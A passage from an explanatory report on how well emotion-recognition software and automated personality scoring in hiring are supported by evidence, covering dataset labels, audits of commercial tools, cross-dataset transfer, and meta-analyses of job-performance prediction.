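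Detecting facial movements is itself difficult. Barrett and colleagues report that programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit photographs of people who posed facing the camera. In a 2017 contest with less controlled pictures, accuracy fell below 83%. Newer programs may do better, and a buyer can check by having trained coders examine the same pictures. But even if a program detects lowered brows perfectly, it still has to link them to anger, and that link comes from the labels.

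Researchers labelled the faces in early datasets with the expressions they had asked people to make. For JAFFE, released in 1998, ten Japanese women performed six expressions. Such collections were small and looked little like everyday life, so from the 2010s researchers searched the web for emotion words and had annotators choose an emotion for each picture. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, describe two of the most popular of these newer datasets. AffectNet has about a million images, of which annotators labelled some 290,000 by hand. RAF-DB has 29,672 images, and its basic set uses the label that most annotators chose. The annotators for both datasets could not ask the people in the photographs how they felt.

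### Posed, perceived and felt emotion

Suppose a bored shop assistant smiles because the manager insists on it, and customers think the assistant is happy. A program that outputs "happy" is right about the pose and the customers' impression but wrong about the feeling. Whether the developer counts the output as correct depends on which of these three the label records.

| Target | Source of the label | What a correct prediction reveals |
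|---|---|---|
| Posed emotion | The instruction an actor received | Which emotion the actor tried to show |
| Perceived emotion | The judgements of people who saw or heard the recording | What similar observers would probably answer |
| Felt emotion | The person's own report, during the event or soon after | What the person would report feeling |

In voice recordings, the emotion a speaker was told to act often differs from the one listeners hear. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) used an Italian collection of 6,902 clips in which 431 speakers acted out anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutrality, sadness or surprise. Five listeners then judged each clip. A single judgement matched the acting instruction 66.4% of the time. The most common answer among the five matched it for 79.1% of clips, because a vote corrects some individual errors.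 Agreement was highest for neutral clips, at 92%, and lowest for fearful ones, at 67%.

A developer has to choose between the two sets of labels, and a program's score depends on the choice. The best program that Giordano and colleagues trained on the acting instructions recovered them with a balanced accuracy of 82.5% across the seven categories, while the best one trained on the listeners' top answer reached 74.6%. The higher score doesn't make the instruction a better label, because the two programs were predicting different things about the same recordings.

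Giordano and colleagues argue that adding annotators until they agree does not settle what the labels record, because agreement concerns reliability, while the choice of label determines what the system is supposed to predict. On 1,792 clips in their data, all five listeners chose the emotion that the speaker had been instructed to act. Posed and perceived emotion match on these clips, but nobody knows what the speakers felt, because they may have acted the emotion convincingly without feeling it.

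Felt emotion is also the hardest of the three to measure. According to Barrett and colleagues, no objective measure of the body or brain reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore mostly ask people what they feel. Some people don't notice an emotion or can't put it into words, and others may not want to admit to it, so a mismatch with a self-report does not prove a program wrong. But a vendor who dismisses self-reports needs other evidence of what people feel, and an annotator's guess from a person's photograph is not better evidence than that person's own report.

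### Ekman's basic emotions

The idea that a face reveals a feeling owes much of its scientific standing to Ekman. In the basic-emotion view, a few emotions each evolved with a typical facial expression that people everywhere can recognise. These emotions are usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Supporters of this view expect people to sometimes leave out part of the expression, or hide it because of social rules about what to show. But they assume that the typical expression appears often enough when someone feels the emotion, and seldom enough otherwise, for others to infer the emotion from it.

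The theory has become less strict over time. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists fear and anger among the emotions with a facial expression, and jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude among those that appear to have no unique one. Under this framework, an emotion can have evolved without a universal facial expression, because showing an emotion sometimes does more harm than good.

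Much of the classic evidence came from matching tasks, in which people look at a posed face and choose an emotion word from a short list. *From seeing to showing* suggests that the early dominance of basic-emotion theory helped turn research towards how people perceive expressions and away from how they produce them. Matching tasks measure agreement about perceived emotion, and according to Barrett and colleagues, they inflate that agreement because the list limits the possible answers. When other researchers offered words such as "determined" or "puzzled" for a scowling face, participants routinely chose them.

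Results also depended on who judged the faces. In the 1960s, Ekman photographed the Fore people of Papua New Guinea and labeled the emotion in each face based on what he knew about the situation. When researchers later showed the same photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who live in the same country, their answers matched Ekman's labels no more often than chance, whether they picked from a list or used their own words.

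### How often the expected face appears

To infer anger from a scowl, an observer needs to know how often angry people scowl and how often everyone else does. Barrett and colleagues call the first rate "reliability", by which they mean what medical researchers call sensitivity, not the consistency of a score. If the second rate is low, they say the scowl has "specificity" for anger. They also ask whether both rates hold across situations and cultures, and whether independent evidence confirms that the person has the emotion. For reliability and specificity, they adopt a scale on which 70–90% is strong support, 40–69% moderate and 20–39% weak.

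Barrett and colleagues rely on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which researchers tried to evoke an emotion and recorded people's facial expressions. Measured sensitivity was weak, with the predicted expression appearing in 22% of emotional episodes on average. The averages for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. The strength of the expression correlated .31 with the measure of emotion. There is no comparable figure for specificity because most of the studies did not report how often the same expression appeared without the emotion.

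Individual cases suggest specificity is a problem too. Many researchers regard the Duchenne smile, which also raises the cheeks, as a sign of genuine happiness, but people who are not happy can produce it on purpose. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

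People do make the expected faces when researchers ask them to. When college students in several countries posed the expressions they thought they used for anger, fear and surprise, their faces matched the predictions moderately to strongly. These poses reflect what the students believe about expressions. A model trained on posed pictures learns patterns that reflect such beliefs, which may explain why these models do well on other posed pictures.

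Durán and Fernández-Dols later published a stricter version of their meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). They found an average co-occurrence of only .13 when they counted complete expressions, and .23 when they also accepted partial ones. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was .30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. The 2021 paper refines the evidence in the 2019 review but does not independently confirm it.

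*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply by Witkower, Rule and Tracy, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It notes that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects reported in meta-analyses of social and personality psychology. The association does show that faces have something to do with feelings. But a correlation of .30 means that the two measures share only 9% of their variation. Psychologists can reasonably call that effect large, but a buyer can also reasonably consider it far too small for a product that labels one person at one moment.

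### What professional actors do with their faces

Critics could object that laboratory experiments evoke weak or muddled emotions, which are unlikely to produce the expected faces. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied people who had every reason to make their faces clear. They used 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had written detailed scenarios for professional actors to portray. In one scenario, a motorcyclist leaves a bar just as someone backs a Porsche into his Harley.

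A group of 839 participants read the scenarios without seeing the faces and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. Three trained coders recorded the action units in every photograph. Le Mau and colleagues then compared the actors' faces with the textbook expression for the emotion in each scenario. The match was moderate for fear, happiness, surprise and awe, though only two scenarios were about awe. It was weak for the other emotions. Actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and half of all scowls occurred in scenarios that were not about anger. The expected faces were no more common in the most intense scenarios.

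Schatz's actors were portraying emotions, so the study cannot show what a face does when someone is really angry. Still photographs also don't capture the timing of a movement. The study comes from one side of the dispute, since Barrett is one of the researchers. But it weakens the idea that a skilled portrayal is a clear example of an emotion. If professionals portray anger in many ways, a dataset in which every angry face scowls probably leaves out much of what anger looks like, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation.

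### Expression beyond six categories

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues published a reply, *Mapping the Passions*, alongside the 2019 review. It describes the long argument over six emotions and their matching facial expressions, and proposes replacing it with a much richer map of experience and expression. According to *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, a summary by the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, they argue that facial expressions are meaningful even if they don't match six categories one-to-one. They would also measure the voice, body and head movements to capture expressions such as an embarrassed smile.

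The best evidence for this position is *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which uses the right criterion, people's own reports of what they felt. It compares these reports with 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 short videos, mostly from viewers in North America, Europe and Japan. The reports had 21 distinguishable dimensions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. Many movements accompanied similar experiences in Japan and the other regions but differed in intensity. A program that ignores this difference would underestimate feelings in one population and overestimate them in another.

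These results suggest that faces carry some information about feelings, as Barrett and colleagues also accept. They don't establish that a program can tell what a particular viewer feels. A pattern can hold across tens of thousands of reactions and still fail to predict what most individuals feel, and the same study reports "massive individual differences" in experience. The viewers were also reacting to videos chosen to evoke emotion, which is an easier setting for emotion recognition than an ordinary workday.

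Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions emotion has. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes how the researchers behind this approach started with 34 emotion categories, found videos for each and applied a new statistical method to viewers' choices among the 34. Barrett and others suspect that the method is biased towards recovering the categories it started with. A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a system with 21 outputs needs the same validation as one with six.

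Both sides have a stake in the debate. Barrett has built a rival theory of emotion, and Cowen founded Hume AI, a company that sells software for analysing expression and lists papers by Keltner, Brooks and Cowen on its website. One of those papers rejects the sharp boundaries between emotions that basic-emotion theory assumes. So neither side supports the design of the old Emotion API, which assumes that each emotion has its own facial expression and the software only has to detect it.

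### The chance that a scowl means anger

A vendor usually reports how often the program recognises angry people. The customer sees a scowl and needs the reverse probability, that this person is angry. The two can differ greatly, because the answer also depends on how common anger is. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(angry | scowl) = P(scowl | angry) × P(angry) / P(scowl)

Suppose that 5% of people are angry at a given moment, and that 30% of angry people and 10% of other people scowl. These rates are illustrative, though the 30% figure is close to what Le Mau and colleagues found. Among 1,000 people, the rates would give the following numbers.

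| | Scowling | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not angry | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Of the 110 people who scowl, 15 (about 14%) are angry. A program that detected scowls perfectly and reported anger each time would be wrong in about six out of seven of those reports. It would also miss 35 of the 50 angry people. Its overall accuracy would be 87%, mainly because it would be right about the 855 calm people who don't scowl. But a program that never reported anger would be 95% accurate.

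The scowl raises the probability of anger from 5% to 14%, so someone guessing which of two strangers is angry should pick the one who is scowling. This is consistent with the positive correlations in the meta-analyses. But a 14% probability is a poor basis for telling a manager that an employee is angry.

A test set with a large share of angry people can conceal the problem. If a vendor tests the same program on 500 angry and 500 calm people, and 150 of the angry people and 50 of the calm ones scowl, 75% of the program's reports of anger are correct. That figure is higher than in the earlier example only because a larger share of the people are angry. Anger is also overrepresented in the actors' photographs, where it was the subject of 128 of the 604 scenarios, or 21%. Actors scowled in 30% of those scenarios, and half of all scowls occurred in the other scenarios, so actors scowled in roughly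 8% of the others. At those rates, if anger were as rare as in the earlier example, a scowl would mean anger about 16% of the time instead of half.

Watching for longer may not help much. If someone scowls while concentrating, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second will record the same misleading scowl in each one, so averaging the results won't correct the error. A lower rate of scowling among people who aren't angry would help, but it would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6% for half the scowls in the example to mean anger. A developer might get closer to that rate by learning how each user looks when concentrating, which requires each user to report some feelings first.

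### What audits of the datasets found

Developers began using pictures from the web partly to avoid posed expressions. To check how well this worked, Khan and Stinson sampled 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, with equal numbers for each emotion label. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed.

No established method exists for telling a posed photograph from a spontaneous one, so the researchers devised their own. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised. For other expressions, they looked for a recognisable actor in a film, a plain single-colour background, or a person looking straight at the camera in artificial light. These signs are sensible but fallible. People can fake a Duchenne smile, in which the cheeks are raised, so some smiles counted as spontaneous may have been posed. The percentages also don't give the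 share of posed images in the full datasets, because the two samples contain equal numbers of each emotion while most pictures in the full datasets are of happy people. The percentages are still high enough that a good score on either dataset is weak evidence that a system can recognise spontaneous expressions.

Khan and Stinson also tested one model per training dataset on FairFace, a large collection of faces with labels for perceived race. They then checked a sample of the predictions for visibly smiling faces that had been classified as showing anger, sadness, contempt or disgust. Among people with these negative predictions, the share who were smiling was 23.4% for white people, 33% for Black people, 35.2% for Indian people, 35.6% for East Asian people and 37.7% for Southeast Asian people.

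Part of that gap could arise if the photographs of some groups contain more smiles, so a firmer test would compare how often smiling faces from each group get a negative label. The errors are still serious, because they involve visible smiles. The models may therefore be failing even at perceived emotion, and researchers can show this without better data on what people feel. A company that used such a model to watch for hostile customers could send security staff to people who are smiling.

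### Moving a model to another dataset

If annotators of different datasets agreed on what an angry or fearful face looks like, a model trained on one dataset should do nearly as well on another. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat tested this in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026), using three leading models and three collections of web images (AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW) that share the same seven categories. The table gives the accuracy of POSTER++, the best of the models.

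| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

The version trained on RAF-DB is right 92% of the time on new images from RAF-DB and about half the time on images from the other two datasets. Some of that drop is because RAF-DB is easier, since even the versions trained on other data score higher on RAF-DB than on their own test images. Comparing versions within a column removes this difference, because all of them are tested on the same images. In each column, the version trained on that dataset scores highest, by 15 to 25 percentage points.

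Jamróz and colleagues attribute much of this to the labels, since each team of annotators had its own conventions. ExpW contains many images labelled neutral, and the model trained on it classified too many AffectNet faces as neutral. Differences in image size and quality probably contribute as well. The test can't separate these causes; that would require a second team to label the same pictures. A customer who reads "92% accurate" therefore learns how well the model reproduces one team's labels on that team's pictures. Accuracy also overstates how well the models perform across emotions, because happy faces are common and easy to recognize. The F1 score, when averaged over the categories, gives rare emotions such as fear and disgust as much weight as common ones. For POSTER++ trained and tested on ExpW, it is only 0.50, against an accuracy of 73%.

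None of these tests measures what the people in the pictures felt. Perfect transfer between the three datasets would show that annotators share a labeling convention, but the people might still have felt something else.

### Passengers who feel unsafe

Makers of automated cars would like to know when a passenger is frightened, and a camera is less intrusive than electrodes or a questionnaire. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a moving simulator that reproduced drives from a real test track. The car took a bend and stopped at a sign, driving either calmly or more aggressively, and in some runs a pedestrian crossed the road. Throughout the drive, participants rated their comfort by turning a knob between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable) while a webcam filmed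 their faces.

As expected, participants used the knob to report discomfort in the bend and under braking, and they reported more when the car drove aggressively. During aggressive driving, comfort fell twice as far when the pedestrian was present. The facial software could analyse 24 of the participants, and 15 of them showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. Of the other nine, eight showed an expression that the software classed as happy and four showed one that it classed as surprised, so some showed both. The software never classed fear as a participant's dominant emotion.

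Passengers may have looked happy because they were nervous, relieved, or enjoying the simulator. Nobody was in danger, and nobody pressed the emergency stop, so the experiment is weak evidence about terror in a real near-miss. But a car would have to detect mild unease to slow down before passengers lost trust in it. An earlier simulator study that van Elburg and colleagues cite had a similar result. Of 31,180 images of passengers in critical driving conditions, software classified 94.3% as neutral, 4.4% as happy, and none as fearful.

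Software in a car that relied on those outputs might classify passengers as enjoying hard braking. Engineers would then adjust the driving style in the wrong direction, which is worse than having no sensor.

### Adding context, voice and language models

Van Elburg and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the car's motion and the passenger's skin conductance, and its output correlated well with the reported discomfort. This is encouraging because the network was trained to predict the passengers' own ratings. But the car's motion is information about the situation, and since most people dislike sharp braking, a model could predict the average passenger's discomfort from the braking alone. A developer could test whether skin conductance adds anything by comparing the full model with one that uses only the car's motion. The difference matters most for passengers who react unusually,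 because the car's motion can't identify them.

Observers who know what has happened to someone also rely heavily on that knowledge when they interpret the person's face. In a second part of the actors' study, Le Mau and colleagues asked some participants to rate the faces alone and others to rate each face together with its scenario. Ratings of the two together had a median correlation of .84 with ratings of the scenario alone and .66 with ratings of the face alone.

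A language model that accepts images and text can use context in the same way. Given a photograph of a traveller and told that the airline has cancelled the flight, it will probably describe the traveller as frustrated, and most observers would agree. This may be a real improvement over a program that analyses only the traveller's scowl, but the model would have given the same answer without the photograph. If annotators supply the correct answers after reading the same description, the model can score very well by making the same assumptions about cancelled flights as they do, even when those assumptions are wrong because the traveller is relieved to stay at home.

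Emotion recognition from voice raises the same issue. In the experiments by Giordano and colleagues, the programs tended to confuse the same pairs of emotions that listeners did, such as fear with sadness and joy with surprise. Training on all five votes, instead of only the winning answer, produced probabilities that followed the listeners' disagreements more closely. This is a good way to preserve uncertainty about perceived emotion, but it makes the program a better model of listeners without adding any measure of what the speaker felt.

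Even when people across cultures widely agree on a label, it still records their perception of the face. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had closely similar meanings across the cultures it studied. This supports using one system in several countries to predict what people will see in a face, but it doesn't show how often the person with that face has the corresponding feeling.

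More inputs could still fix the fault if developers trained and tested their systems on self-reports. Barrett and colleagues recommend following individuals across many situations and recording the face, voice, posture and surroundings together, because several weak signals may add up to a useful one, especially in a model fitted to one person. The large video study gives some reason to think faces would contribute something. A vendor can measure how much they add beyond information about the situation by removing the camera's input and checking how much worse the predictions become.

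### Products that need only perceived emotion

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face service that inferred emotional states. It closed them to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. The company cited the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of emotion, the difficulty of inferring emotions from faces consistently across regions and groups, and privacy concerns. It kept the option of using the technology in Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

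That exception makes sense if the app describes what is visible. A blind person in a conversation may want to know that the other person is smiling, which a sighted person would see. The user can then interpret the smile using everything else they know. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that vendors describe their software as detecting facial movements.

Perceived emotion is also the right target for some other products. Someone rehearsing a speech wants to know how they will come across to an audience, so a program that correctly detected their nervousness would be of little use. Giordano and colleagues mention a search tool that finds recordings listeners would hear as joyful. For an archive of performances, the actor's instruction might be the better label. In each case, the vendor can validate the product against the people whose judgement matters, and should report how often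 those people disagree.

A vendor that claims to detect feelings, whether in a car, a classroom or a recorded job interview, has to meet a harder test. Suppose a company wants to sell software that detects frustration in people using an online tax form. It could film several hundred users filling in real forms and ask them at random moments how frustrated they are, without showing them the software's output. It would keep some users entirely out of the training data. For those users, it would report what share of frustrated moments the software detected and what share of its detections were correct, at the rate of frustration that actually occurred and separately for different groups. It would also compare the software with a simple rule that reports frustration whenever someone has entered the same field three times, because if the rule does as well, the company can improve the form without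 filming anyone.

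## Checking stability and prediction: personality scores in hiring

Emotion recognition estimates what someone feels at one moment, while a personality score is meant to indicate how a job applicant will behave for months or years. The score should therefore stay about the same whichever file, profile or camera it came from. It also has to predict job performance, or the employer has no reason to use it.

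Employers have given applicants personality tests since the early 1900s, often against the advice of psychologists. A 1965 review by Guion and Gottier found little evidence that the tests predicted performance and concluded that it was hard to recommend them "with a clear conscience" (recounted in Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022, *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*). More psychologists accepted the tests in the 1990s, when the Big Five became the standard description of personality, though some still consider the predictions too weak to be useful.

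### Traits, types and inferred scores

The Big Five are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and dependability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (compassion and trust) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Vendors often reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability. Each trait is a scale, and people's positions on it change slowly. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Costa and McCrae in which questionnaire scores taken six years apart correlated .63 for agreeableness and .83 for emotional stability and openness.

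The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire popular in corporate training, places people in one of 16 types instead. It divides each of four scales into two categories, such as extraverted and introverted, and combines the results into a code such as ISTJ. Many people score near the middle of scales like these, so a small change in their answers can move them to the other side. Suppose each scale had an excellent retest correlation of .90, scores followed a bell curve and the cut fell in the middle. About 14% of people would change sides on any one scale. If the four scales were independent, about 46% of people would get a different type the second time. The instability comes from turning the scores into types, since the scores themselves would have barely moved.

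Two vendors built candidate-screening products around DiSC, which scores people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Rhea and colleagues found little research on whether DiSC is reliable or valid for hiring, and the DiSC website describes the scores as "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

A personality score can also be poorly supported when the trait it is meant to measure is well supported. A conscientiousness questionnaire asks about many habits that researchers chose to cover the trait. A program that infers conscientiousness from a CV has only the applicant's wording, layout and work history, and one that uses a game has only the applicant's moves. Evidence for the questionnaire therefore doesn't support the scores these programs produce.

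Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, describe a way to identify the assumptions behind such a program. An auditor records the tool's name, the stage of hiring at which it is used, its goal, its data and how it works. The auditor then writes down the assumption that connects the data to the goal, and where that assumption came from. For Pymetrics, which had applicants play games, Sloane and colleagues list the assumption that gameplay predicts success at work. For Humantic AI, which scores CVs and social media profiles, they list the assumption that personality is a good predictor of job fit. They worked from public material, and the exercise identifies assumptions without testing them. It is useful because audits of hiring software usually look only for differences between groups such as men and women, and a program that scored everyone at random would pass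 such an audit.

### The same applicant in a different file

Rhea and colleagues tested the more basic assumption that an applicant's score doesn't depend on irrelevant details of the application. They audited Humantic AI and Crystal, which both produce DiSC scores from CVs and LinkedIn profiles. Humantic AI also produces Big Five scores. Both systems let employers rank candidates by how closely their personality resembles an ideal one. Crystal advertised 80% accuracy and Humantic AI 80–100%, but neither explained how it defined accuracy.

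The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 supplied a CV and 92 a LinkedIn address. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the researchers submitted versions of the same person's material that differed, as far as possible, in only one respect, then correlated the two sets of scores. They adopted a common psychometric standard for tests that affect individuals, which requires a correlation of at least .90 and preferably .95. The table gives each product's lowest and highest correlations across the traits it scored.

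| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | .82 to .92 | .98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the CV | Not tested | .08 to .69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the CV | .23 to .53 | −.31 to .30 |
| Same CV scored again a month later | Identical scores | .96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile scored again 7–10 months later | .53 to .87 | .23 to .77 |

Crystal and Humantic AI both scored consistently when given the same file twice. That shows only that the program repeats its calculation, though a vendor could truthfully advertise it as near-perfect reliability. Scores were much less consistent across different files for the same applicant. For two students, Crystal's steadiness score rose from about 30 to about 60 when a PDF replaced plain text, and for two others it fell by about half. The two products' format results aren't strictly comparable, because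 Crystal was tested on PDF and plain text, and Humantic AI on PDF and Word files.

Replacing the CV with a LinkedIn profile changed the order of the candidates almost completely. Crystal scored both on the same day, so neither a software update nor a change in the student can explain the difference. The Humantic AI figures in that row are less precise because they come from only the 27 students whose CVs didn't mention LinkedIn. But both vendors let an employer rank one candidate's CV against another's LinkedIn profile, and nothing in the audit suggests that such a ranking reflects personality.

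When a CV contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, Humantic AI linked the two and from then on returned the LinkedIn profile's scores for any document with that email address, even a blank page. In one case, it linked a student's profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference. The researchers could also change a LinkedIn profile's scores by submitting a linked CV that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

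The students were similar in age, education and field, which tends to lower correlations, so a wider range of applicants might have produced higher ones. Some of the Humantic AI comparisons used scores taken about four months apart, and a LinkedIn profile can change a good deal in that time. The exact numbers therefore call for caution, but these limitations don't explain how saving a CV in another format could double someone's steadiness score. The products may have changed since 2021, but a buyer can repeat most of the audit cheaply. Rhea and colleagues spent about $3,000 on subscriptions and published their software.

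Passing such an audit would not make a score valid. Rhea and colleagues mention an automated phone interview that the journalist Hilke Schellmann tested by speaking only German or Chinese. It still produced a score for competence in English.

### Scores from recorded interviews

Video adds more irrelevant details that can affect a score. Cambridge researchers Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth worked with computer science students who built a "Personality Machine" that estimates the Big Five from a person's image. According to the university, changes in facial expression, clothing, lighting or background could produce radically different readings. Euan Ong, one of the students, says models of this kind often pick up accidental correlations between personality and properties of the image, such as brightness. The students built a toy version of what they believed companies used, so their results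 don't show that any particular product has this fault. An employer can check for it by asking a few volunteers to record the same answers in two rooms.

Hickman and colleagues built more serious models and tested them in more ways. They collected 1,073 usable mock interviews from online workers and students, and extracted data on each person's words, voice, and face and head movements. They then trained one set of models to predict the interviewees' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire, and another to predict the average Big Five judgement of several trained raters who had watched the videos.

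The choice of training label made a large difference, as it did in emotion recognition. Hickman and colleagues tested each model on interviews with different people and questions from those in its training data. Scores from models trained on raters' judgements of personality correlated .37 on average with new raters' judgements, and .64 for extraversion. When models were trained on questionnaires in which interviewees described themselves, their scores correlated less than .10 with new interviewees' answers.

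Both labels measure personality imperfectly, because people flatter themselves on questionnaires and raters see only a few minutes of behaviour. For conscientiousness, the trait with the best record of predicting job performance, raters' judgements correlated only .09 on average with interviewees' own answers. Most of the evidence that conscientiousness matters at work comes from questionnaires, so a vendor whose model reproduces raters' impressions can't rely on that evidence.

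The features the models used also raise doubts. In all three samples, people who spoke more words received higher scores for both extraversion and conscientiousness. Louder and faster speech also raised extraversion scores, and long words raised conscientiousness scores. Hickman and colleagues consider the common features relevant to their traits, and some clearly are. But applicants who talk more aren't necessarily more dependable, and word count can't help separate two traits when it raises the scores for both.

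To measure stability, the researchers had 99 other students answer the same questions twice, usually one to three weeks apart. Scores from the models trained on raters' judgments had an average correlation of .50 between the two occasions. The correlation was .70 for extraversion but only .23 for emotional stability. The average is far below the .90 standard for decisions about individuals. The software may still be no worse than the method it replaces, because people give different answers in a second interview, and interviews with human interviewers a year apart correlate at only about .30.

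Hickman and colleagues also compared models trained on different sets of interviews, using one model to score the first occasion and another to score the second. The scores correlated at .66 for extraversion and .05 for emotional stability. Two vendors using the same method but different training interviews could therefore agree very little about which applicants are emotionally stable.

HireVue, one of the largest companies in the field, once claimed that its video assessments gave "excellent insight" into social intelligence, communication skills and personality traits (quoted in slides for *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025). In January 2021 it announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces because its own research showed that this added little to the analysis of what they said. In the models that Hickman and colleagues trained on raters'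 judgements, words likewise accounted for at least 80% of the weight for agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. Dropping facial analysis removes one source of irrelevant variation, but the vendor still has to show that a score based on words is stable and predicts performance.

Language models have made such scores much easier to produce, since they can judge a transcript without special training. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, try to improve these judgements using interviews that people have already rated. Their system first converts a video into a written description of what the applicant said, how they sounded and what they did. It then searches another collection of interviews for people who behaved similarly, and picks examples from among them with a wide range of personalities. The system gives these examples and their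 human ratings to three language models, which each score the new applicant from 1 to 5 on every trait. It then averages the three scores for each trait.

The two collections use different questions, so an account of organising a team project might count as evidence of extraversion in one and of conscientiousness in the other. The system therefore rewrites the old examples to fit the new questions. It reduced the mean squared error by 43.8% on one collection of 644 people and by 17.0% on another of 677, compared with the best method that used no rated examples.

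The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the predicted and actual ratings, and it can fall without the model ranking applicants any better. Suppose people rated three applicants 2, 3 and 4. A model that scores them 3, 4 and 5 puts them in the right order but has a mean squared error of 1. A model that gives all three a 3 does not rank them at all, yet its error is 0.67. Language models tend to rate people too favourably, so showing them rated examples may correct their average rating without helping an employer choose between applicants. Vendors should therefore report correlations as well. Even perfect agreement with the human ratings would not show how well an applicant will do the job.

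### How well personality predicts job performance

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the best summary of the evidence on prediction. It lowered most of the accepted figures because earlier summaries had made an error in correcting for missing data. Researchers usually know the job performance only of people who were hired. If the employer used the test to choose them, the low scorers are missing and the correlation between test and performance looks smaller than it would among all applicants, so researchers raise it to compensate.

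When an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among those hired falls to 60% of the original. This justifies raising the correlation by about two thirds. But in roughly 80% of the studies, the people tested were existing employees whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the right correction for those studies is usually below 10%. Earlier researchers had often applied the large correction to all the studies.

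Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) updated some of the estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The table compares the new estimates with those in Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, which employers and researchers had relied on for decades. The last column shows how much the correlation varies between settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
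|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .21 | .02 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Extraversion questionnaire | Not given | .11 | −.06 |
| Agreeableness questionnaire | Not given | .10 | −.08 |
| Emotional stability questionnaire | Not given | .09 | −.01 |
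| Openness questionnaire | Not given | .06 | −.03 |

A structured interview asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers by set rules. It predicts job performance twice as well as the best general personality questionnaire. Personality questionnaires predict better when they ask how people behave at work instead of in general, with correlations with performance ranging from .12 for openness to .25 for conscientiousness. Sackett and colleagues see a wider pattern in which methods that sample the work itself, or knowledge of it, tend to predict better than measures of general attributes.

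A vendor of automated interviews may quote the .42 for structured interviews, but that figure comes from interviews in which people score the answers for their relevance to the job. If software instead estimates agreeableness from a recording of the interview, it replaces the scoring that made the interview useful, and it would need its own studies of whether its estimates predict job performance. In 2023 Sackett and colleagues wrote that they were still waiting for a comparable body of evidence on AI-scored interviews, games and essays.

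Hickman and colleagues took a first step by comparing their automated scores with students' marks and test results. Scores for extraversion and conscientiousness correlated with high school marks at .11 to .22 in one group of students, but had almost no correlation with university marks. Extraversion scores also correlated negatively with mathematics test scores. Adding the automated scores to the human ratings and questionnaires sometimes improved the predictions slightly. These results suggest the scores contain some useful information, but marks are a poor guide to how someone will perform as a nurse or salesperson.

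A weak predictor can still be useful if it adds information that other predictors miss. Sackett and colleagues averaged the results of every possible combination of five common methods and found a correlation of .47 with performance, not far below the .51 from older estimates. So an employer might reasonably add a short conscientiousness questionnaire to a structured interview. To justify a more expensive automated score, the vendor would have to show that it improves on that pair.

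### What an unstable score costs the employer

Instability and weak prediction are connected, because random errors in a score hide whatever relation the trait has with performance. Errors in the measure of performance do the same. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

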